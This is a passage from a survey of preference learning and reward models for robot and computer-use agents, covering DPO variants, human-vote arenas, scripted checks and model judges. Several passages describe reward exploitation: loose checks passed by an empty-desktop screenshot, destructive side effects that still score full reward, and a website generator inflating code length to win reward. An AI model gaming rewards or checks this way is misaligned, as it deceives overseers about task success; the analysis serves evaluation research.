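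Agreement with people was weaker on 1,000 items with finer human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.55 for Robometer's comparisons and 0.42 for its scores, compared with 0.49 and 0.38 for RoboReward-4B. The higher correlation for comparisons supports the decision to trust them over scores, but both still differ considerably from the human ratings.

The team also generated robot videos guided by either its own reward model, TrustRoboReward, or RoboReward. In 68 paired comparisons, a majority of three human judges preferred the TrustRoboReward video about 69% of the time. No physical robot acted on the reward.

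### What a recorded outcome leaves out

If one robot arm sets a glass down gently and another bangs it on the table without breaking it, both attempts count as successes. Robometer isn't trained to rank one above the other, and its progress targets rise to 1 for both. A person would probably prefer the gentle one. Likewise, a record of whether PEBBLE's Walker moved forward would not have shown whether it used one leg or both.

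Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grip stability, so it may not detect a problem until it becomes visible. Its eight-frame limit also means it can miss brief events. If the arm bumps into a person's hand and then carries on, the frames used for later progress estimates may not include the one that showed the bump. The team proposes adding a separate output for dangerous states, which would need its own safety labels.

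An instruction can specify part of how the robot should do a task. RBM-1M includes tasks such as stirring three times, and in one test task the robot must place a computer mouse while avoiding another object. A video in which the robot violates such a condition can serve as a failure. But the instruction has to state the condition, and few people would think to ask a robot not to bang the glass.

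People could supply these preferences by comparing successful attempts, and Robometer's preference loss could accept them without any change. But policies learn from the progress estimate, which has the same target at the end of both attempts, so the model might learn to prefer the gentle arm and still give both arms the same reward. One solution would be to base the reward on the preference output. The team already uses this output to rank recorded segments, but not to train policies by reinforcement learning.

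## Training robots and GUI agents on preference pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without using a reward such as Robometer's progress estimate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* for language models of up to 6 billion parameters. On tasks such as summarising text, it did at least as well as fitting a reward model and then running PPO. Many robot and GUI policies are built on similar models and assign a probability to each possible action, so the same loss can train them.

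### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose every behaviour A has some reward r(A), and training should maximise the expected reward without moving the policy far from where it started. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting policy. The objective is

E[r(A)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(A)/π₀(A)) over the behaviour A that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree. A larger β keeps them closer together.

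The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

π*(A) = π₀(A) × exp(r(A)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible behaviour, which is far too expensive. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(A) = β log(π*(A)/π₀(A)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference r(A) − r(B). If A and B start from the same situation, β log Z is the same for both and cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for a pair in which A is preferred:

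loss = −log σ(β [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

The log-ratio of the two policies replaces the reward model's score. Each update makes A more likely and B less likely, with a larger change when the current ratios rank B above A. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, a language model could degenerate.

### Pairs of whole trajectories

For an arm or a phone agent, A is a trajectory. Its probability depends on the policy's choices and on how the environment responds. The environment's part is the same under both policies, so it drops out of the ratio and leaves a sum over steps:

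log(π(A)/π₀(A)) = Σₜ log(π(aₜ|oₜ)/π₀(aₜ|oₜ))

Here aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is what the agent observes. The derivation is exact only if the environment responds predictably. Otherwise the formula for the best policy would also make lucky responses more likely, which no policy can do.

For example, a user asks a phone agent to turn on WiFi. The agent succeeds in attempt A but gets lost in the menus in attempt B. The table shows how much more or less likely each action has become since training began.

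| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | open settings, ×1.2 | tap Network, ×1.25 | switch WiFi on, ×1.2 | | 1.8 |
| B | open settings, ×1.2 | tap Display, ×0.8 | go back, ×1.0 | tap Bluetooth, ×0.625 | 0.6 |

The log-ratios add up to log 1.8 = 0.59 for A and log 0.6 = −0.51 for B. With β = 1, the predicted probability that A is better is σ(0.59 + 0.51) = 0.75. The loss is 0.29, down from 0.69 at the start, when every ratio was 1.

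Opening the settings multiplies both products by 1.2, so the factor cancels and the pair gives no training signal for this step, even though the step was correct. The loss penalizes the other three actions in B equally, including going back, which was a sensible way to recover from the wrong menu.

Trajectory length also matters, because training on long trajectories can reduce the loss through tiny changes to many unimportant actions, without changing the decisive one much. If training made every action 1% more likely, a 50-step trajectory would become 1.6 times as likely and a 200-step trajectory 7.3 times as likely.

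### GRAPE: the best and worst of five attempts

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2024) applied this summed loss to OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA model. The policy attempted each task five times, and a program paired the best attempt with the worst without any human comparisons.

The program's score is the sum of 2 points for success, 0.01 times the log-probability that the policy assigned to its own trajectory, and 0.01 times a term that is larger when costs are low. Success therefore mainly determines the ordering, and the other two terms, which come from models, refine it. To calculate the costs, a vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a plate and placing it. Other vision models locate key points in the images, and GPT-4o writes cost functions for collisions and path length.

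In the Simpler-Env simulator, the starting policy succeeded in about 29% of trials, and one round of GRAPE raised this to 43.1%. Pairing a random success with a random failure gave only 34.6%, so the choice of pairs mattered. Two more rounds of GRAPE brought the average success rate to 44.9%.

Removing the cost term lowered the result from 43.1% to 36.8%, which is hard to explain from the printed formula. If costs are never negative, the term lies between 0 and 1, and its weight of 0.01 makes it too small to change many rankings. Either the team calculated the term differently or part of the drop was due to chance.

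On a real robot arm, 75 attempts at 15 tasks yielded 30 training trajectories, one pair per task. The team then ran each policy ten times on each of 30 tasks. GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of trials, compared with 39.3% for DPO on step-by-step preferences and 32.3% for behaviour cloning.

The program can also use the costs to rank one success above another, which isn't possible with Robometer's recorded outcomes. With a stricter limit on collision costs, the real robot's collision rate fell from 53.3% to 29.8%. A version that favoured short paths needed 126 steps instead of 142, but collided in 58.5% of trials.

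### Learning from a supervisor's interventions

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, object that GRAPE needs paired trajectories under the same conditions, which they consider infeasible in the real world. This claim is too strong for short table-top tasks, since GRAPE's team did collect such attempts, although someone has to put the objects back each time. But comparing two actions at the moment before a robot knocked over a cup would require the robot to try both from that moment, and no one can return it there.

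The HAPO method gets its labels from a person who supervises the robot as it works. When the supervisor sees the policy run into trouble, they take over with a hand controller. Software then follows a fixed rule, labeling the ten actions before the takeover as undesirable and all the others, including the supervisor's corrections, as desirable.

These labels apply to single actions, so the actions don't need to be paired. The loss comes from Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO. KTO compares each action's log-ratio with a shared baseline, the current KL divergence from the starting policy, whereas DPO compares the log-ratios of two actions. Training pushes the log-ratios of desirable actions above the baseline and those of undesirable actions below it.

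The ten-step rule is crude. The team recorded its real-robot demonstrations at 20 actions per second, and at that rate ten actions last half a second. If the supervisor notices a bad grip two seconds late, the grip counts as desirable.

HAPO also adjusts for how OpenVLA represents movement. The model encodes each movement as discrete tokens, and the loss penalizes small errors in movement as much as large ones. HAPO therefore measures the distance between the predicted and recorded movements. It gives more weight to desirable actions that the policy still predicts badly and to undesirable ones that it still nearly reproduces.

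In simulation, the team collected 50 supervised attempts for each of four tasks. The starting policy succeeded in 40.5% of trials. The success rate was 39.0% after behaviour cloning on the new data, 41.5% with GRAPE's loss, 43.5% with KTO and 48.0% with HAPO. Most of HAPO's advantage over KTO came from one task, making coffee, where HAPO succeeded in 60% of trials and KTO in 48%. DPO did worst, at 37.0%, but its rejected actions were the policy's predictions with random noise added, so this result doesn't show how well DPO would learn from real mistakes.

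In the real-robot task, the team trained a robot to fit a square piece onto a stick, using 100 demonstrations and 20 supervised attempts. They then moved the stick, changed its colour or changed the tablecloth.

| Training | Original scene | Stick moved | New tablecloth | New colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 65% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Behaviour cloning on the new data | 65% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
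| GRAPE's loss | 75% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| HAPO | 85% | 55% | 30% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so HAPO beats GRAPE's loss by only two or three trials in each column. Both methods beat behaviour cloning by a wider margin, which suggests that the failed actions contained useful information, since cloning can only copy the good ones.

### UI-TARS: two actions on the same screen

Matched pairs are easier to obtain for GUI agents. A saved screenshot and the history of earlier steps preserve the agent's input, so a person can write a better action for that step without repeating the attempt. *UI-TARS* (2025) describes a GUI agent from ByteDance whose training uses such pairs.

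The agent in *UI-TARS* first practised on hundreds of virtual PCs. Annotators then found wrong steps in its attempts and wrote the action it should have taken, with a short line of reasoning. The correction is the preferred action and the agent's own is the rejected one. The loss compares these two actions after the same history, although Hu and colleagues describe the pairs as successful and failed trajectories. Shared early steps and differences in trajectory length therefore don't affect it. The ordering came from a person, but nobody had to run the corrected action to check that it worked.

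The annotators also wrote the next step for cases where the agent had already made the mistake. In one example, the agent clicks the close button while trying to bookmark a page, and the preferred next action is to reopen the page and try again. Ordinary demonstrations rarely contain such recoveries, because annotators try to avoid errors while recording.

DPO is the last of three training phases. The first two teach the agent what to do, using screenshots, demonstrations and corrected actions, but don't use the rejected actions. The paper evaluates the DPO model only on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks checked by scripts, where it found the most benefit from DPO. Its results on other benchmarks come from the model before DPO.

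### GPT-4o scores candidate clicks

Correcting steps by hand is slow. In *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*, Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade actions instead. They used the grades to improve a 2-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS that can run on a user's own machine. For each recorded screen and instruction, the model proposed ten actions. GPT-4o received all ten, along with the correct answer from the dataset, and scored each action from 0 to 100.

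The team built preference pairs in two ways. The first paired the correct answer with every candidate that scored below 80. The second paired higher-scoring candidates with lower-scoring ones. A model ranked the candidates, but in the first kind of pair it determined only which ones were rejected, because the preferred action was already in the dataset.

With a limit of 15 actions per task, training on both kinds of pair raised the OSWorld success rate from 6.91% to 9.33%, or about nine more of the 369 tasks. With a limit of 50 actions, the rate fell from 8.83% to 8.24%, but this comparison is uncertain because hardware failures affected some of the longer runs. Luo and colleagues also suggest that errors build up over longer attempts. In some failures, the agent kept repeating the same wrong action. The training pairs compare single actions on recorded screens, so they give the agent little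 practice in getting out of such loops.

### TIPO: when users want different things

*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies phone tasks where, unlike in the cases so far, the better trajectory depends on the user. Someone who cares about privacy may want the agent to open a link in a private window, refuse optional permissions and log out afterwards, while someone else may prefer the fastest route. Both routes complete the task, so a success test can't rank them.

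Eight annotators performed 151 tasks twice, once as a "privacy-first" user and once as a "utility-first" user. This took about 320 hours, or roughly an hour per trajectory. The agent's input includes the type of user it is working for, and the trajectory recorded for that type is the preferred one. Each task's two trajectories therefore give a preference pair for both types of user, with the order reversed. The annotators followed written rules for each role rather than stating their own preferences.

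Lin and colleagues compare trajectories step by step. The privacy-first trajectory often has extra steps, so they fill the gaps in the shorter one with a "no action" placeholder. A plain step-by-step DPO loss would sometimes teach the agent to prefer the placeholder. It would also weight tapping a search box as heavily as refusing access to the user's location. The summed trajectory loss needs no placeholders, but it too gives every step equal weight.

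The TIPO method makes two changes. It ignores any position where the preferred trajectory has a placeholder, and it multiplies each remaining step's log-ratio difference by a weight between 0 and 1, based on how much the two actions differ in their effect on privacy. Written rules set the scores behind these weights, and a language model helps recognise actions that mean the same thing.

The main measure, compliance, averages how fully the agent reproduces protective actions for privacy-first users and convenient ones for utility-first users. TIPO scored 46.2, compared with 31.9 for DPO and 36.9 for behaviour cloning. The untrained model scored 40.7, mainly because it chose convenient actions for everyone. It scored 16.1 on protective actions, compared with 42.9 for TIPO. Removing the step weights lowered TIPO's compliance to 35.5, and removing the placeholder rule lowered it to 38.9.

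The agent trained with TIPO also behaved recognisably differently for the two kinds of user in 66.7% of test tasks, compared with 59.3% for the agent trained with DPO. The overall percentages for this measure are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that there were 27 test tasks and TIPO led by two. Every trained model matched the human recordings on about 65% of steps, so TIPO changed how the agent did the tasks without making it better at them.

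### What training without a reward model saves and loses

DPO needs the policy, a frozen copy of its starting version and a file of preference pairs. It doesn't require training a reward model, and the policy doesn't have to act while it learns. Learning without acting is useful for GUI agents because, as Hu and colleagues point out, each step in a live interface takes between half a second and two seconds, and a wrong click may delete a file or buy something.

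A reward model can score new attempts that nobody has labelled, so reinforcement learning can correct the policy in whatever situations it reaches. DPO learns only from the existing preference pairs. If a phone agent trained with DPO meets a login page unlike anything in those pairs, its behaviour there depends on how the network generalises from other screens.

Even on familiar screens, the loss constrains only how the probabilities of the two trajectories change relative to each other. In the WiFi example, A became 1.8 times as likely and B 0.6 times as likely. Factors of 0.9 and 0.3 would give exactly the same loss, but the agent would then be less likely to follow the good route than before training. The lost probability would go to actions that appear in neither attempt and nobody has compared. The KL penalty in the original objective covers everything the policy does, but the DPO loss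 is computed only on the recorded trajectories.

A reward model can also fail in unfamiliar states, as it did when the Pong agent played endless rallies. Rafailov and colleagues leave open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar situations compared with an explicit reward. New labels on the current policy's behaviour help with both approaches. GRAPE collects fresh attempts in every round, and HAPO alternates between supervised work and training.

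Search before training can help preference pairs cover more situations. Agent Q, a web agent in Hu and colleagues' survey, explores many possible paths through a website while a model evaluates the pages it reaches. Successful paths become preferred examples and failed ones become rejected examples. Its language model's success rate on real booking sites rose from 18.6% to 81.7%.

A method can also keep a separate scorer but skip reinforcement learning. In *JevVLA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze the robot policy and train a network of about 80,000 parameters to score its proposed actions. The robot then takes the best-scoring action or adjusts its movement to improve the score. Depending on the benchmark, the preferences come from recorded success and failure, expert corrections or closeness to a demonstration. Success rates rose by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points on five simulated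 benchmarks.

The experiments with GRAPE, HAPO and TIPO compare preference losses with each other and with behaviour cloning. None of them trains a policy with a reward model fitted to the same pairs, so they don't show how much omitting the reward model improves or reduces performance.

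## Computer-use agents: human votes, scripted checks and learned judges

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks GUI agents by human votes. On its website, a user thinks up a task, two agents attempt it, and the user votes for the better attempt overall. The resulting ranking differs in places from those of benchmarks such as OSWorld, which use scripted checks. Other teams use vision-language models as judges, which need neither a person's time nor a new script for every task.

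### One task on two identical desktops

The user chooses Windows or Ubuntu and one of more than 600 prepared starting states, with websites, programs or files already open. The user can also upload their own files. After the user types a task, two randomly chosen agents work on it at the same time on identical virtual machines, with a limit of 50 steps each. The user watches both replays side by side and votes for one agent or a tie. The site reveals the agents' names only after the vote.

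Users also mark each attempt as correct, partially correct or wrong. A vote alone doesn't provide this information, because it only compares the attempts with each other. If one agent deletes the wrong file and the other gets stuck on the first screen, the user may vote for the second because it did no harm, although neither did the task.

Kovuru and Jannu (2026) describe their company's arena in *CoArena*. Judges there can call both results unacceptable or abstain instead of choosing between them. The arena sends a random share of the pairs to three judges instead of one, to measure how often judges agree. It also prioritises matches whose result is hard to predict from the current ratings, much as the 2017 method prioritised clips on which the reward models in its ensemble disagreed.

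Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes, 1,773 from unpaid visitors and 1,645 from paid workers on the recruitment site Prolific. They kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents after removing duplicate tasks, requests that didn't need a computer (such as telling a joke), and attempts with technical faults. They also removed tasks that needed an account, a payment or a system-level change such as a reboot, so the votes leave out some of the jobs where a mistake would harm a user most.

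According to the paper's appendix, paid workers supplied 682 of the final votes. If so, filtering removed 59% of the paid votes but only 14% of the unpaid ones. People who visit the site with a task in mind may write more suitable tasks than people paid to invent one.

To measure agreement, the team had three annotators judge 100 of the recorded attempts. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.78 for correctness, 0.72 for preferences, 0.70 for efficiency and 0.68 for safety. The annotators mostly agreed with each other, but these figures don't measure how often they would agree with the user who wanted the task done, who may have had something in mind that the instruction left out.

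### From votes to ratings

The team fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, but gives each agent a single strength β instead of scoring each attempt:

P(agent A beats agent B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

It then converts the strengths to the Elo scale with 1000 + 400 log₁₀(e^β). On this scale, a 50-point lead means users should prefer the stronger agent 57% of the time. The top-ranked agent, Claude Sonnet 4, has 1,167 points and the lowest-ranked, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has 829, which gives Claude a predicted win rate of 87.5% over Gemini.

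These ratings can't serve as a reward for training, because every attempt by Claude Sonnet 4 has the same rating, whether it booked the right hotel or the wrong one. A reward model would have to learn to score each attempt from the instruction and the screenshots, much as Christiano and colleagues' model learned to score short clips.

About a third of the votes were ties, including those where both agents did badly. The paper describes how it handles them in two ways. It counts a tie as half a win for each agent, which would pull the two ratings together. But it also models a tie as the average of the two win probabilities, which is always one half, so ties would have no effect on the ratings.

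The table shows the five agents whose ranks the paper compares across benchmarks. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web test agents only on websites. The ranks cover only these five agents, which all date from 2024 or 2025.

| Agent | Arena rating | Attempts users judged correct | Arena rank | OSWorld rank | WebVoyager rank | Online-Mind2Web rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,167 | 52.0% | 1 | 1 | – | – |
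| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,140 | 52.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1,092 | 49.9% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 1,064 | 37.4% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,023 | 35.8% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The arena and OSWorld rankings differ only in the order of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5, although Wang and colleagues report striking reversals. (One figure in the paper contradicts the leaderboard by placing Operator above UI-TARS-1.5 in the arena, and that order would increase the difference from OSWorld.) The arena ranking differs more from those of the two web benchmarks, which both place Claude 3.7 Sonnet below Operator and UI-TARS-1.5, while arena users preferred it to either.

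The gap between scripted checks and human votes is most striking for CoAct-1, an agent that can run code as well as click. Its reported success rate on a revised version of OSWorld was 60.1%, a record when it appeared. In the arena, it came fifth of 12 and users judged 41.8% of its attempts correct, though it had only 110 votes.

Small gaps in the ratings may be due to chance. For an agent with 400 to 500 votes, the 95% confidence interval should extend roughly 30 points either way. The paper reports that the intervals for the two leading Claude models don't overlap, which is hard to reconcile with their 27-point gap. UI-TARS-1.5 is 48 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the one disagreement with OSWorld is probably real, though the gap isn't large enough to be sure.

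### Why the rankings differ

The arena's tasks differ from those in the benchmarks. Instructions average about 17 words and often leave out details. About 42% of tasks involve finding information and 31% involve creating something, such as a slide or document. Many tasks have no single right answer.

To test how the tasks affected the ratings, the team had a language model classify 1,000 tasks as similar to OSWorld's (207) or different (793). The team then computed separate ratings for the two groups, keeping the agents and the voting the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in both groups, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks similar to OSWorld's, which fits its higher rank on OSWorld.

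This is weak evidence because each of the seven agents appears in only about 60 of the 207 votes. The margin of error is therefore around 80 points either way, while all the ratings in this comparison lie within about 120 points of each other.

The agents' set-ups differ too. In the arena, an agent receives a screenshot and its last few steps. The arena uses the developer's own computer-use software where it exists, as it does for OpenAI and Anthropic, and runs other models in its own general-purpose program. The set-up can greatly affect results. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents took over desktop tasks just after an earlier agent had made a mistake. GPT 5.1 completed 23.4% of the tasks by itself, but 55.8% when another model, Jedi, worked out where on the screen to click. GPT-5's eighth place in the arena may therefore partly reflect the program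 it ran in.

The step limit also affects how agents rank. Wang and colleagues cut off 100 pairs of recorded attempts after 15 steps and collected new votes on them. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the original, although the tasks, agents and style of judging were the same. An agent that plans carefully at first and finishes at step 30 looks worse if the recording stops at step 15.

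Finally, users may value things that a scripted check ignores, such as elegant or friendly behaviour. Such tastes can't explain much of the disagreement with the benchmarks, because votes in the arena closely follow correctness. Ranking the five agents in the table by their share of correct attempts gives almost the same order as the votes, with only the two leading Claude models swapping places, by 0.3 percentage points. However, users decided for themselves what counted as correct, so a difference between their standards and the benchmarks' could still explain much of the disagreement.

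Operator is a partial exception. Users judged its attempts correct 12.5 percentage points less often than those of UI-TARS-1.5, yet its rating is only 28 points lower. One possible reason is that Operator makes good use of an action that lets agents ask the user questions. Agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. But Claude Sonnet 4 also asks well, so part of this pattern may be that strong agents ask questions.

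When both attempts were correct, users showed no consistent preference for the faster or shorter one. They tended to vote against agents that repeated the same action and for agents that noticed their own mistakes. In a study of 100 cases, an agent could win the vote without finishing the task if it had understood the request and made visible progress.

A vote depends on what the replay shows. CoAct-1 does part of its work in code, and Wang and colleagues report that some of its errors don't appear on the screen. A user may see only that the agent stopped after three steps with the wrong result. A user could also vote for an agent without seeing that its code had damaged a file.

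Applying scripted checks and human votes to the same attempts would separate these causes better than comparing leaderboards. DeepMind's scripted rewards in the 3D house had a similar weakness, because agents' rankings on scripted tasks only moderately predicted their success with people.

### How a scripted check works and fails

In one task from Bu and colleagues' paper, the user asks the agent to export a LibreOffice Impress presentation as a PNG image and save it on the desktop as res.png. The user adds that the default export settings are fine.

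For a scripted check of this task, software could first restore a saved copy of the machine with the presentation open. When the agent stops, a program would check that the desktop has a file called res.png, confirm that it is a PNG image, and compare it pixel by pixel with one the programmers exported in advance. The attempt would earn 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

In the recorded attempt, the agent opened the export window, chose PNG and then tried to save without changing the file name. The check would correctly return 0 because there would be no res.png.

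But if another agent exported the slide at twice the default resolution, the pixel comparison would reject it, even though the user said only that the default settings were fine and would probably accept the sharper image. If the presentation had several slides, the comparison would also reject a different slide from the one the programmers exported, even though the instruction doesn't specify which to export.

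Programmers can loosen the check, but this causes other errors. If the check only tests whether res.png exists and is a PNG image, a screenshot of the empty desktop earns full reward.

Scripted checks can also miss harmful side effects. An agent could delete all the other slides, save the presentation over the original and then export the remaining slide correctly. The check only covers res.png, so the attempt scores 1 even though the user has lost the other slides. The programmers could also have the script compare the presentation before and after the attempt, but only if they anticipated this kind of damage.

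A check of the final state can also miss part of the request. One arena user asked the agent to put a password on a PDF and then reopen the file to verify it. The file is the same whether or not the agent reopened it. The user preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct attempt to UI-TARS-1.5's partially correct one.

*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) is a set of recorded attempts at OSWorld tasks, used to test automated judges. Experts judged the attempts again rather than relying on OSWorld's scripts for the labels. To count as a success, an attempt had to reach the state the user asked for without causing changes that someone would have to undo. Harmless extra clicks were acceptable.

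Scripts still have one clear advantage over people and models that judge from screenshots, because scripts can read the machine's files. In one *CUARewardBench* task, the agent has to compress an image to under 600 KB in the image editor GIMP. A script can look up the size of the finished file, but the screenshots never show it, so a person or model can't tell from them whether the agent succeeded.

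### WebJudge and ZeroGUI on 500 tasks

Bu and colleagues needed to judge attempts at 20,000 desktop tasks and decided it was infeasible to script a check for each one. They compared two ways of using language and vision-language models as judges but did not test scripted checks.

The adopted version of WebJudge works in three stages. A model first lists the states the task requires, such as an open export window and a file with the right name. A vision-language model then describes what changed from one screenshot to the next. Finally, a language model compares these changes with the list and decides whether the agent succeeded. The other judge comes from ZeroGUI, a method for training GUI agents without human labels, and decides by a vote among several model judgements.

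The team had one agent attempt 500 tasks, applied both judges, and asked experts to check the results. WebJudge's answers matched the experts' on 90.0% of the attempts, and ZeroGUI's matched on 76.6%. The experts reviewed the judges' answers instead of assessing the attempts independently, which may have raised agreement somewhat.

The judges make very different kinds of error, which these percentages don't show. Bu and colleagues also report F1 scores of 77.3% for WebJudge and 66.5% for ZeroGUI. F1 is 2S / (2S + E), where S is the number of successful attempts that the judge accepted and E is its number of errors. WebJudge made 50 errors and ZeroGUI made 117, so their F1 scores imply that they accepted 85 and 116 successful attempts, respectively.

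The agent therefore had at least 116 real successes, because ZeroGUI accepted that many. It had at most 135, because WebJudge accepted 85 and could have missed no more than 50. This determines the errors within a narrow range:

| Out of 500 attempts | WebJudge | ZeroGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 85 | 116 |
| Successes rejected | 31 to 50 | 0 to 19 |
| Failures accepted | 0 to 19 | 98 to 117 |

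WebJudge rejected roughly a third of the successful attempts but accepted few failures. ZeroGUI accepted nearly all the successful attempts, but about half of the attempts it accepted were failures. Labeling every attempt a failure would have matched the experts' verdicts on 73 to 77% of the attempts, about as often as ZeroGUI did.

In reinforcement learning, accepting a failed attempt is usually worse than rejecting a good one, because it rewards a mistake. The robot arm that practised with RoboReward had the same problem. Rejecting a good attempt wastes it and may discourage good actions, but a policy can't exploit that error to gain reward.

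Bu and colleagues used WebJudge to sort attempts for behaviour cloning rather than reinforcement learning. From each task's starting state, their system explored many paths, returned to the points where the agent had gone wrong and looked for ways to recover. Models judged whole attempts and single steps, without any human comparisons, and the team trained a new agent only on the steps judged correct.

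With 100,000 training steps from each source, an agent trained on this data completed 21.4% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 16.1% for one trained on human demonstrations. So a judge that is wrong about one attempt in ten can still select useful data. But some of the attempts came from stronger agents than the one being trained, so the new agent may have learned as much from their skill as from the judge's selection.

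### Judging attempts and single steps

*CUARewardBench* tests judges on 272 attempts by seven agents. Experts marked 139 of the attempts as successes and 133 as failures. They also labelled 346 individual steps as helping or hurting the task, choosing steps that mattered for the outcome, including good steps that weren't obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable.

The team tested seven vision-language models on attempts where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The best model, GLM-4.5V, judged 82.0% of the attempts correctly with the instructions that ZeroGUI gives its judge, and 80.1% with stricter instructions that also ask for the first mistake and any unnecessary steps.

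As in the test by Bu and colleagues, the judge was lenient with ZeroGUI's instructions: GLM-4.5V accepted 93% of the successes and 29% of the failures. With the stricter instructions, it accepted 77% of the successes and 16.5% of the failures.

The effect of these errors depends on how often the agent succeeds. If 25 of 100 attempts succeed, the lenient judge accepts about 23 of them and 22 of the 75 failures, so about half of the rewards go to failures. This matches ZeroGUI's result on the 500 tasks, where roughly a quarter of the attempts succeeded. If only 5 of 100 attempts succeed, as may happen early in training or on hard tasks, the lenient judge accepts nearly all 5 and about 28 failures. Even the strict judge would accept 4 successes and 16 failures. A judge's accuracy on a balanced set of attempts therefore overstates how reliable its rewards would be for a weak agent.

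Judging single steps is harder. GLM-4.5V judged at most 67.9% of them correctly, while calling every step good would score 52.6%. Such a judge could provide the dense rewards for GUI agents that are difficult to write by hand, but at this accuracy about a third of the signals would be wrong. But the experts had picked unusually difficult steps, so the error rate on ordinary steps may be lower.

The team examined 53 of the attempts that GLM-4.5V misjudged. In 19 cases it had the right information but reasoned badly. For example, it recognized that an agent had correctly set the decimal separator to a comma, then reversed this conclusion. In 16 it misread the screen, for example by missing that an agent had left the last few characters of a line without strike-through. Another nine errors came from misunderstanding the agent's actions, and eight from a lack of knowledge about the software.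 In one of these eight, an agent had to enlarge the text but magnified the whole screen instead, and the judge failed to distinguish between the two settings, which are separate in Ubuntu. In the remaining case, the GIMP task, the screenshots didn't contain the answer.

Training a model as a judge didn't guarantee better results. SE-WSM learned from 860 attempts at 43 Chrome tasks, with labels from GPT-4o. It recognised only a fifth of the successes and judged 54.8% of attempts correctly, compared with 59.6% for the model it started from. *CUARewardBench* suggests that such narrow training may be enough for web-only tests such as AgentRewardBench, an earlier benchmark for automated judges, but not for ten categories of software. The networks that learned to detect success in DeepMind's Playhouse also had trouble with unfamiliar tasks.

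One way to reduce errors is to let judges abstain. The team ran GLM-4.5V once with each set of instructions and a second model with the strict set, and used the verdict only when all three judges agreed. Unanimous acceptances of an attempt were correct 89.8% of the time, and unanimous rejections 93.3%. The judges gave no verdict on about a third of the attempts and more than half of the single steps.

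Discarding the undecided attempts wastes only computing time, since the agent can make more. But judges probably agree most often on easy cases, so training might leave out the attempts the agent could learn most from. The Youtu-Agent Team raises this possibility and hasn't tested the method in reinforcement learning.

### A reward model for finished websites

These judges decide whether an attempt succeeded, and people provide labels only to test them. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (*Interaction-as-a-Judge*, 2026) trained a reward model on 20,160 human preference pairs. Their method uses a computer-use agent, but the people weren't comparing the agent's behaviour.

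The pairs come from Code Arena, a site where a user describes a website or game and two anonymous models each write one. The user tries both and votes for the better result, so the preferences concern finished software. For the test set, which has the same format, the team removed ties and kept only votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes with the websites.

To gather evidence for the judge, the computer-use agent opens each website and carries out 30 actions, such as clicking buttons and filling in text boxes, while software records the screen. The judge can then detect a frozen game or a button that does nothing, which would be hard to find by reading the code.

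To train the reward model, the team gave a vision-language model the user's request, the code and the recording, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss to output one score per website. The label doesn't depend on how well the agent uses the websites, so the winning website still ranks higher even if the agent misses its best feature.

On 6,858 later pairs, the reward model predicted the user's choice 70.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a version that saw only the code. The gain was larger for Gemini 3 Flash, which the team used as a judge without further training. Its accuracy rose from 65.6% with code alone to 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with a recording. GPT 5.6 Luna showed no significant improvement.

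An agent that clicked randomly chosen buttons also provided some of the benefit. Much of the useful evidence is apparently easy to find once an agent interacts with the website at all. Chi and colleagues note that this works less well for games, where the actions worth trying are hard to list.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes websites, with a reward model that received only the recordings and no code. Training raised the win rate against the original model's websites by 6.7 percentage points. Quality was similar to that from training on a code-only reward, but the share of websites that failed to build was 7.2 percentage points lower and code length grew 35.7% less.

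The difference in length looks like reward exploitation. A reward model that reads code can learn that longer programs tend to win, because ambitious websites need more code. The generator can then raise its score by writing more code. Hiding the code from the reward model prevents this, although the generator might still make a poor website look good in a short recording.

This method could carry over to GUI agents if people compared the agents' attempts instead of websites. People already make such comparisons when they vote in Computer Agent Arena. Wang and colleagues have released these votes, but their paper uses them to rank and analyse agents, not to train one. UI-TARS did learn from human preferences, but through DPO on pairs of single actions.

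The arena's votes would be a small training set for a reward model. Voters picked a winner in about 1,500 of them, less than a tenth of the number of pairs used to train the website reward model, which still mispredicts three choices in ten. Each vote also compares two attempts of up to 50 steps and doesn't show which steps led to the voter's choice.

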